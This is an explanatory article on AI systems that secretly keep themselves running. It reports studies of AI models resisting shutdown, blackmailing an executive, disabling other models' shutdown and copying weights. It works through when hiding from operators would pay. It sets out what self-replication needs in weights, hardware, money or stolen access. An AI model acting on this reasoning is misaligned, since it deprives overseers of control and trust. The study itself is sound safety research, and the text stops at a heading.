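# Hidden persistence of AI systems: how an AI could keep itself running in secret, and how law might forbid it

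## What it means for an AI system to persist in hiding

An artificial intelligence (AI) system persists when it keeps running after its session, task or machine ends, or when it keeps the means to start again. The persistence is hidden when the people responsible for the system do not know about it, either because a person or the system itself conceals it or because nobody is looking. The people responsible are those answerable in law: the developer who built the system, the operator who put it to work, the owner, or the host whose computers it runs on. These are often separate companies, and one may know about the persistence when another does not.

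Hidden persistence mostly concerns AI agents, which are AI models joined to software that lets them take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, over many steps. A chatbot does nothing between answering one message and receiving the next, but an agent can work unattended for hours or days, so it could do things nobody knows about.

A system persists if it keeps running, for any reason. The narrower term "self-preservation" refers to actions by an AI system that make its own shutdown, replacement or alteration less likely, whatever the motive. Much software persists without taking any such action, because a person set it up to keep running.

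### What stays on the machine

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights do nothing on a disk, but anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, so developers of closed models guard the file closely. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download and run. Once copies of such an open-weight model have spread, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

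To use a model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips and starts a program that feeds in text and collects the output. This running process does all the computing and is the easiest part to remove, since it ends when someone stops the program or cuts the power. The weights on the disk are the same afterwards, because ordinary use does not change them.

The model retains nothing of what an agent did the day before, so the software around it keeps short text files with the agent's instructions, its notes on earlier work, a list of unfinished tasks and perhaps the passwords it uses. At the start of each run, the software gives the model this text, and the work resumes from there. The files may amount to a few pages. Anyone who moved them to another computer and connected them to the same model, or a similar one, would have more or less the same agent.

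Self-exfiltration occurs when an AI system copies its own weights to a machine its developer does not control. Self-replication occurs when a system, without human help, sets up a working copy of itself or of another model under the same instructions. Self-replication does not require moving the original weights.

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI reportedly used written notes to pass information between runs. According to CovertSwarm, a security firm, some of the tasks that OpenAI had set for agents under evaluation were accidentally impossible, in one case because a required file was missing. A stuck agent left a message in a shared store of software packages, asking whether another agent had the file. Others replied, and agents began leaving notes for later runs, with credentials, techniques and progress reports, until the store served as a common memory for agents, models and tasks that were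 supposed to be separate. OpenAI noticed when the agents overloaded the store. CovertSwarm's account is second-hand, but if it is right, later agents picked up the notes, and this did not require any agent's process to outlast its task or any weights to be moved.

Most persistence is routine. For example, a person might schedule an AI assistant to start at six every morning, read the previous day's notes, check the calendar, draft a summary of the day, update its notes and stop. After a year it has restarted several hundred times, and in any useful sense it has persisted all year. Backup programs and virus scanners work the same way, so a rule against all persistence would prohibit them as well as the assistant.

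### Authorised or not, disclosed or not

The morning assistant differs from the cases that worry people in whether someone with the right to decide authorised the persistence, and whether the people responsible know about it. These two conditions are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | The morning assistant. Its owner set it up and can find it in the computer's list of scheduled programs. | An engineer, with permission, sets an agent to tidy a company database every night, and later leaves the company. No inventory lists the agent. Two years on, it still runs. |
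| **Not authorised** | An agent brought in to repair a server adds itself to the programs that start with the machine, and mentions this in its report on the job. | An agent copies its instructions and notes to a computer outside the project, so that it can resume later, and leaves this out of its report. |

Both cases in the right-hand column are hidden persistence, but only the lower one involves an agent acting on its own initiative. The engineer's agent did nothing wrong. It became an unknown system when the only person looking after it left, even though its files hadn't changed. Permission can also lapse unnoticed, for instance when a project closes and nobody switches off its agents.

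The table also makes the questions look more clear-cut than they are. An operator may authorise an agent that the host of the computer would never have allowed. Disclosure is also a matter of degree. A line on page 900 of an activity log is available to the responsible people, but that hardly means they know about it.

Some real incidents involve concealment and others inattention. OpenAI's message store belongs in the lower right of the table, but nothing in CovertSwarm's account suggests that the agents were trying to hide. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had found agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model creating fake profiles, attacking service providers and then wiping the evidence. Those agents deliberately removed traces of unauthorised activity, but this would amount to hidden persistence only if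 something was left behind that kept running or could start again.

### Rogue deployments

Researchers who study the cases in the lower right of the table often use the term "rogue deployment". METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". This section uses that definition.

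An older definition is based on safeguards instead. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a post from the AI control laboratory Redwood Research, calls a deployment rogue when it lacks the safety measures that the developer applies to every other use of the model. An AI system could start one by running itself unmonitored inside its developer's data centre or by self-exfiltrating to outside servers. A thief who steals the weights could also start one, as could an employee who skips the safety steps out of laziness. The definition is meant to sort disasters into two kinds. In one, the safeguards are in place throughout but fail to catch what is happening. In the other, an earlier failure lets a copy run outside the safeguards, and that copy then does the damage.

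The two definitions overlap but differ. Redwood Research's covers the case of the lazy employee, who knows the model is running, while METR's would be hard to stretch that far. The engineer's forgotten agent is hard to classify under either definition. It runs without human knowledge, which is enough on a literal reading of METR's "or", although it isn't the first case the word "rogue" brings to mind. Under Redwood Research's definition, the answer would depend on whether the company's monitoring still covers the agent. A drafter who used either phrase in a statute would be choosing how the law treats cases like these.

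METR used its definition to ask how likely a rogue deployment was at the companies building the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. For 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how well one could withstand security and monitoring. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR expected the plausible robustness to increase substantially within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

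There are reasons to treat this as a careful judgement rather than an audit. Each of the four companies could redact the information it had shared, and could have withdrawn without public notice before approving its release. METR also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR described this as an improvement on earlier arrangements.

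### Four events that news reports run together

By the summer of 2026, people were using "rogue AI" in headlines for events with little in common. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, an essay published on 9 October, Sourbut (2026) distinguished four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration from inside. Sourbut worried that without such distinctions people talk past each other, and overreact to some events and underreact to others.

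Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a computer system, through a technical flaw or by tricking a person. Human criminals have done this for decades, so an AI agent that breaks in adds to an existing problem. Sourbut put the global damage from such attacks in the trillions of dollars a year but still considered it largely manageable, because defenders keep finding and repairing weaknesses.

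Developers test agents in a closed-off environment, often called a sandbox, so that nothing the agents do can affect real systems. An agent breaks out when it reaches systems outside the sandbox. Its weights normally remain on the developer's hardware, though, so the developer can still end the episode by stopping the process.

Full escape would remove that option. An agent has escaped in this sense only if a working copy is running on machines the developer does not control. Self-exfiltration is the obvious route for a closed model. The weights of an open-weight model are already outside the developer's control, so an agent would need only somewhere to run them.

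An AI agent infiltrating a company from inside would not have to break through any security barrier, because AI companies already give agents access to their code, servers and research. The agent would use that access for its own purposes. One form this could take is what Redwood Research calls an internal rogue deployment, in which a model runs itself unmonitored on its developer's own computers.

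In October 2026 Sourbut counted the first two as having happened and described full escape and infiltration as hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". An agent running on OpenAI models had both broken out and broken in when it left its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Like many outlets, Scientific American said the agent had "escaped" the test environment, but it also quoted the security expert Alan Woodward, who rejected the idea that the agent had been "running amok".

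The word "escape" blurs the differences between these incidents. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), a summary on an incident-tracking site, describes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot as all having escaped their test environments autonomously. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD does not present it as an official view. The description does not fit at least one of the four cases. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the same headlines by what had failed, and found that OpenAI's agent had exploited a weakness in its containment, whereas Anthropic's case came from a wrongly configured test. In Sourbut's terms, models in a test left connected to the internet can break in somewhere without having broken out of anything. Miner's other two "escapes" were a weakness involving the coding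 tool Cursor and a controlled study with a honeypot, a decoy set up to observe an agent's behaviour.

None of this was full hidden persistence. A break-in or a break-out can be over in minutes and leave nothing running. Full escape and infiltration would give an agent a lasting place to run, but there was no known case of either.

The absence of known cases is some evidence that full escape is still difficult, but a well-hidden deployment is the kind of event that would be missing from a list of incidents. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argued in December that laboratories had moved quickly to lock down their tests after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with what AI systems can do. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for an event that is hard to miss, such as a plane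 crash.

### How the matter reached governments

The idea that an AI system might act to keep itself running is older than any system that could do so. It is usually traced to *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. For years afterwards, mostly theorists discussed the idea.

Governments discussed the wider question of controlling AI at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed international red lines, which are things that no AI system should be able to do or that nobody should use AI to do. One red line was against AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval.

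The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. Its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It lists loss of control among the risks from malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. It makes no specific policy recommendations, but it says that regulating too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Most efforts to manage such risks were still voluntary at that point, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal duties. Later in 2026, bills addressed AI systems that keep themselves running.

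## Why an AI system might act to keep itself running

The oldest explanation is that a system working towards a goal is more likely to reach it if it is still running. The system could therefore act to protect itself without feeling fear or being programmed with a survival instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

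In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form and called it instrumental convergence. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom argued that a few instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Staying on is an obvious candidate, because a system that is off cannot run a warehouse or prove a theorem.

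Strictly, this argument gives a system a reason to keep its work going, and to keep a particular process running only so far as the work depends on it. If an operator replaces the system with a better one that has the same goal, the change serves that goal, so the argument gives the first system no reason to resist. A few pages of notes that let a later run continue the work might serve almost as well as an unbroken run.

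Critics object to the step from "staying on would help" to "the system will try to stay on". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may have many goals, possibly including respect for what people want. Staying on could help with one goal and conflict with another, so whether the system will try to stay on depends on all its goals and how it weighs them, neither of which the argument establishes.

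Thorstad mainly argues against the stronger claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that would accept shutdown when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe would set back most goals, so a system with those goals would have its own reason to stop. This argument is weaker against hidden persistence, because an agent that secretly keeps a scheduled job running threatens no catastrophe, and its goals may give it no reason to stop.

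### What the mathematics covers

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), by Alex Turner and colleagues, turned part of this argument into theorems. The theorems concern finite Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choice over time in which an agent moves among a fixed set of states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues proved that, across many different reward functions, optimal policies tend to keep options open and to stay "alive", meaning they avoid a state that the agent can never leave.

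An AI system might act to keep itself running mostly because staying on leaves more outcomes open than shutting down does. The outcome with the highest reward is therefore more likely to require staying on, even if survival itself isn't rewarded. In a simplified case, suppose an agent can shut down or settle in one of three other states, and each of the four is equally likely to carry the highest reward. Shutdown is then the best choice for one reward function in four. If staying on leads to 99 other states, shutdown is best for one in a hundred.

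The result is about tendencies, and the same paper includes cases in which an action that gains more power is not more likely to be optimal. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extended the result beyond optimal policies to many procedures that can be directed towards different outcomes by changing their settings. However, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says the prediction holds for trained systems "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

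Language models may not meet that condition. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust its weights using rewards for good answers and completed tasks. This does not guarantee that the finished model chooses actions to maximise reward. It may have learned habits that happened to earn reward, or it may imitate the kind of character that its training text describes.

The theorems describe most possible reward functions, but training favours some over others, so what holds for most possible reward functions may not hold for most of the likely ones. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to make the theorems apply better to trained systems by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad considers this implausible because it would mean that a system learns nothing from training about situations it has not met.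 In Thorstad's example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. The theorems therefore show why staying on is useful to many possible agents, but they don't give the probability that a particular language model will act to stay on.

### When a machine would let itself be switched off

A system can also have a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from Omohundro's worry, which Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, had summed up by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The paper then considers what would happen if a robot's only aim were to benefit a human, but it was unsure what would benefit them.

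The robot moves first. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or announce its planned action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

Suppose, for illustration, that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot does not.

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
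- Switching off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The robot does best by waiting. This beats acting by 4, the average loss that the human prevents. For the general version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot facing a perfectly rational human never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

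This reason to defer disappears if the robot is certain. If it is sure the action is worth +10, waiting and acting both yield 10 as long as the human makes no mistake, and even the smallest chance of a mistake makes acting the better choice.

The robot's reason to wait for the human can also disappear if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields 6 − 10*e*, which is better than the 2 from acting only while *e* is below 40%. A robot that is 95% sure of its action gets 9 by acting and 9.5 − 10*e* by waiting, so it defers only to a human who errs less than 5% of the time. In this simple case, the robot defers as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch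 it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

A robot loses this reason to allow shutdown if its goal has nothing to do with what the human wants. The human's decision to switch it off then contains no information about the goal and is only an obstacle to it, like a power cut. Even a robot with the right aim could be confidently wrong about what people want.

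### When hiding would pay

A robot that defers in the off-switch game gains from keeping the human well informed, because an uninformed decision is worth less to it. An agent that values its own continued operation, for whatever reason, has different incentives. Suppose its operator plans to shut it down and continued operation is worth 10 to it. The agent could comply, object openly or try to keep running in secret. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real system.

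| Choice | Chance of staying on | Cost if it fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Object openly | 5% | 0 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 |
| Hide | 20% | 1 | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 |

Hiding has the highest expected payoff even though it fails four times in five, because open objection hardly ever works and a failed attempt to hide leaves the agent only slightly worse off. That could be true of an agent that is about to be shut down anyway. If the chance of hiding successfully is *q*, the expected payoff from hiding is 10*q* − (1 − *q*), or 11*q* − 1. Hiding is worse than objecting, which yields 0.5, when *q* is below about 14%, and worse even than complying when *q* is below about 9%.

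Open objection can also become a better choice than hiding without any improvement in detection. At a 20% chance of success, hiding is worse than objecting if the loss from failure rises above about 1.9. Objecting would also be better if people took objections seriously enough that one in eight succeeded, in which case it would yield 1.25.

The example assumes that the agent compares its options in this way and gives no value to doing as people ask. If the agent valued compliance at more than 1.2, it would comply. Experiments are needed to determine whether anything like the value of 10 exists in current models, and how it compares with their training to follow instructions.

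### Palisade's shutdown tests

The best-known test of whether models allow themselves to be shut down was run by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, and first published in 2025. As Thorstad describes the design, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the researchers told the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown, and they counted it as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

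The main criticism is that the models had conflicting instructions. The researchers had told them to complete the problems, and shutdown would interrupt that work. A model that carried on might have been trying to complete the problems as instructed.

Schlatter and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". They concluded that some leading models may resist shutdown under certain conditions, and that this resistance can be hard to eliminate.

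According to Thorstad, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and resistance fell to zero. It stayed there when the team added that a more capable system would replace them. This is strong evidence against a persistent drive to survive in those models, though Grok 4 was not among them.

Conflicting instructions probably explain most of the resistance, but instrumental convergence is still relevant. A model that avoids a shutdown to finish maths problems is treating staying on as a means to a goal, which is what Bostrom's thesis describes. The tests do not show a general preference for staying on that carries over from one task to the next. If the task is the only source of resistance, an operator can remove that resistance with a clear instruction, as long as they foresee the conflict.

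### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested a more extreme situation in its 2025 study of "agentic misalignment". It put 16 models from several developers in the role of an email agent at a fictional company. From the emails, a model could learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that day. No instruction mentioned blackmail. In the main version, Anthropic also gave the model a primary goal of serving American interests, which the fictional company was abandoning.

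Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times for each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. In a control version without a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. The threat, the conflict or both therefore caused the blackmail.

To separate the two, Anthropic removed the assigned goal and stated that the replacement would have exactly the same priorities. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero. Instrumental convergence explains GPT-4.1's behaviour fairly well, since removing the goal also removed its reason to keep running. It explains Claude Opus 4's behaviour less well, because a system that cared only about the company's priorities should not have objected to being replaced by a better system that shared them.

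In this version, some models reasoned in writing that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad. Others distrusted the claim about the replacement, or went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from an inherent desire for self-preservation, from faulty reasoning or from distrust of the set-up, but suspected a combination.

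In a different scenario, the models were promised that they would stay in place and faced only a conflict over goals. All 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs. Harmful behaviour in tests like these is therefore not always evidence of self-preservation.

The scenario was contrived, as Anthropic acknowledged. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models. They had also closed off the alternatives, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind. Anthropic defended the test by saying that it was looking for early warning signs and that similar situations become more likely as companies give agents more work. It knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time. Because the scenario was designed to elicit harmful behaviour, the rates are weak evidence of how often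 that behaviour would occur elsewhere.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reported on Google DeepMind research from March 2026 that traced such findings largely to prompts stressing the importance of achieving the goal. Without this language, the risk of scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing, and the researchers said that businesses hardly ever write such prompts. This fits the fall in GPT-4.1 but is harder to reconcile with the result for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had given no explicit goal in the second version.

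### Playing a part

The models might also have recognised the scenario as fiction and played along. To check this, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. In 500 runs, the model concluded that it was in a test 64.8% of the time and in real use 21.4%. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs it called tests and in 55.1% of those it called real. If the model had been playing a part, it should have blackmailed more often in the runs it called tests. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produces its behaviour, and Anthropic did not treat the result as conclusive.

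Anthropic's later research supports a different version of the role-play explanation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from its training text, probably from science fiction. Most of its safety training had used ordinary chats in which it had no tools. Harmful behaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced this behaviour, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

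If this is right, the model has no deep attachment to its own survival, but its behaviour could still be harmful. An agent with a real email account would send the executive the same message whether it was calculating or acting out a story.

Newer models do much better. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports a blackmail rate of zero in this evaluation for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, so its score is less informative. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on them. Its rate was near zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Anthropic said that training directly on the test risks suppressing the behaviour without removing its cause, and that its methods could not yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. The improvement does show that training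 can change the behaviour a great deal, which is consistent with Omohundro's qualification "unless explicitly counteracted".

### The two-role benchmark

Asking a model whether it wants to survive is not much use, because developers train models to say no. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, April 2026) instead tested 23 models for inconsistency, using 1,000 computer-generated scenarios. Each scenario compared a system already in use with a possible replacement. The replacement scored better on average, by up to five percentage points.

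Each model judged every scenario twice with the same performance figures, once in the role of the current system and once as its proposed replacement. A model might reasonably decide that a small improvement does not justify switching, but it should then reach the same decision in both roles. The "self-preservation rate" is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended itself in both roles.

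The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 and 61.3% for GPT-5.2, but only 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model's general ability did not predict its rate. The bias was greatest when the improvement was small. In the role of the current system, models tended to bring up switching costs and risks that the scenario had not mentioned, but as the candidate they dismissed the same costs.

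A model given a role could simply be arguing for that role. To test this, Migliarini and colleagues added a neutral version in which the model compared two outside systems. Its neutral verdicts generally agreed with those it gave as the candidate. In the most biased models, they often disagreed with those given as the current system. This suggests that most of the distortion came from resisting replacement. When the improvement was small, though, the neutral judge also tended to keep the old system, so some of the inconsistency in those cases comes from the model overselling itself as the candidate.

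The wording affected the results here too. One Qwen model's rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% when the researchers called the replacement a fine-tuned version of the old system, and to 32.1% when they told the model that it should accept replacement. Giving models more time to reason also lowered the rate. If the bias came from working out that survival is useful, one might expect more reasoning to strengthen it. Migliarini and colleagues cautioned that the rate may have fallen because models with more time noticed they were in a test.

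A low rate does not always show good judgement either. In a version with real model names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores. The researchers accept that the rate describes choices and cannot establish motives. Models in the test also only make a recommendation, so the results cannot show whether a model would act to prevent its replacement.

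### Protecting other models

Also in April 2026, a team led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, drew attention to models that protected other models. In the setup Kahn described, an agent at a fictional AI company had to grade another model or manage the server that held that model's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The agent could learn from documents that it had worked with this model before, but nobody asked it to protect anything.

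All seven models in the study acted to protect another model from shutdown at significant rates. Some inflated the other model's scores, and some disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied weights in up to 97% of trials. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the study's version for the machine learning conference ICML, reports the behaviour in an eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5.

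Knowing about another model also changed how some models handled their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of the other model, compared with 1% when it did not.

Instrumental convergence is a poor explanation for why a model would save another model. Doing so did not help with the assigned task, and Song told Kahn that the prompts had not stressed the importance of any goal. That answers the objection from Google DeepMind's research, but the cause is still unknown. The team's possible explanations include role-play, imitation of patterns in training text, a concept of harm that safety training had made too broad, and a genuine inclination to preserve models.

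Song replied that the practical consequences are the same whatever the cause. This is reasonable if the behaviour also occurs in ordinary use, but less so if it depends on a story about a threatened colleague. The team found that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied weights when it ran in the agent software that companies use, although the scenario was still invented. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from Song's research centre, added that other researchers had replicated the results, and that the term "peer-preservation" described the behaviour without implying consciousness or intent.

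### Open objection and ordinary work

One model in Song's study, Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly objected (the middle row of the comply, object or hide table). It openly refused to carry out tasks that would shut the other model down, called them unethical and sometimes tried to talk the user out of them. Song did not know why it differed from the rest, which tended to act covertly. The difference matters a lot to a person in charge, because an open refusal leaves them free to do the job by other means.

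A later experiment found that open interference was more common than hidden interference. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave twelve recent models the role of an agent that had objected to an experiment at an AI company. The agent's own survival was not at stake. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid interference in 200 runs, although they sometimes interfered without permission and told the team. The researchers warned against using the figures to rank models because they had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by testing them on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

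The best evidence on ordinary work comes from Krakovna's more recent research at Google DeepMind. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, with opportunities to pursue instrumental goals. The models did not scheme unless prompted. They also showed little sign of recognising a test, which makes the result more convincing than if the test had been obvious. When the prompt encouraged the model to be strongly goal-directed or gave it a hidden goal, it sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage. An operator who wanted an agent to keep itself running indefinitely might well write such a prompt.

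## What a self-sustaining AI system would need

An agent that nobody looks after usually stops eventually, because someone closes the account, a bill goes unpaid or the machine breaks. A self-sustaining agent would avoid this by paying for and renewing its own computing. It would need a model it can run or rent, hardware, either money or stolen access, and a way to replace copies that people remove.

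A hidden system does not always have to obtain all four itself. An agent running in secret inside its developer's data centre already has the model, the chips and the electricity, but it loses them all at once if the developer finds it. An agent that has to sustain itself outside the data centre must obtain all four.

Researchers have tested for these abilities since 2023. That year, a report by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, from the group that later became METR, used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems. The agents they built from the language models of the time could complete only the easiest of their tasks.

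### A model to run or rent

A model's weights are hard to move. Palisade Research, the group behind the shutdown tests, used an open-weight Qwen model whose files totaled about 119 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second would need about 26 hours to send them. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills a terabyte and would take more than nine days. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said that files this large are hard to move unnoticed. To copy a closed model, the agent would also have to get past the developer's security first.

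With an open-weight model, the agent can download the files. In Palisade's tests, some agents fetched the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they were on, although nobody had suggested it.

An agent can also leave the weights where they are and pay a company for access to a model. It then has to copy only its text files. In OpenClaw, a free agent program that became popular in early 2026, the files that distinguish one agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes, and anyone can download the rest of the program. The same home connection would send those files in 0.04 seconds.

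Some writers call an agent that spreads in this way a "personality self-replicator". The process can start innocently. An owner might ask an agent to set up a second copy of itself on a rented server overnight. The agent rents the server through the owner's account, installs the program, copies its files across and starts the copy. There are then two agents with the same instructions and notes. This becomes hidden persistence if the owner forgets about the second agent, or if the second agent makes a third without telling anyone.

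An agent that rents access to a model cannot act without a company that may refuse to serve it. If the company recognises and blocks the agent, every copy that uses that company could stop on the same day. The agent could switch to another company, or to an open-weight model on a rented machine, but a different model might follow the notes less capably or refuse to follow them. An agent that carries its own weights does not depend on a model supplier, but it needs far better hardware.

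Text files are also easy to change. Agents edit their own notes, so copies of an agent come to differ. Copies whose notes happen to make them better at staying running and spreading will become more common. This is natural selection, and it could produce persistent agents even if none of them had a goal of surviving. This is still a prediction, and researchers have not yet observed it at scale.

### Hardware

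*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the report on Palisade's replication tests, indicates what hardware a capable open-weight model requires. A 119-gigabyte model with 122 billion parameters ran on two H100s, which are specialised data-centre chips. Renting the pair costs $5 to $8 an hour. Two smaller models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, each ran on a single older chip at $1 to $2 an hour, and Air and colleagues consider them small enough for the best consumer graphics cards.

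Only a small fraction of the servers reachable over the internet have suitable chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have these chips and are both reachable and poorly protected. An agent that rents its model avoids this obstacle because it needs only a small, ordinary server, which some hosting companies offer free.

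### Money or stolen access

An agent that rents either a model or a machine has to pay every month. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define the break-even point as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*,

where E[*R*] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period and *C* is its cost of operating over the same period. The cost covers running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers and storage, transaction fees, and the work wasted on failed attempts.

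Qu and colleagues mention an agent that, according to its builder, published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly $29 a day. The cheapest single chip in Palisade's tests costs $24 a day, which would leave $5 for everything else, while the pair of H100s costs at least $120 a day. Such an agent could barely pay for one small copy of itself. To pay for a second, it would have to double its income, and a second copy writing the same kind of blog post might take readers from the first.

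The main evidence against self-funding in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (April 2026) was the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent in the 2025 figures the paper cited managed 2.5%, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Even a high score would not show that an agent could support itself. The index does not subtract what the agent spent on each project, and Qu and colleagues complain that hardly any test measures revenue and cost together. The index also supplies the projects, whereas a self-sustaining agent would have to find clients, get paid and deal with complaints.

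An agent may not need a bank account to pay for models and servers. Some companies that sell access to them accept cryptocurrency, and whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it. Early experiments already combine a chatbot with a wallet. Truth Terminal, for instance, has its own social media account and holds cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues note that most of these agents depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of novelty coins, so one change in a platform's rules could ruin them.

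If an AI system runs on stolen access, the machine's owner pays for the chips and electricity. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining this way would give an agent both free computing and an income. But theft gives the victim a reason to look for the agent, a risk that an honest customer of a hosting company does not face.

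### Four levels of independence

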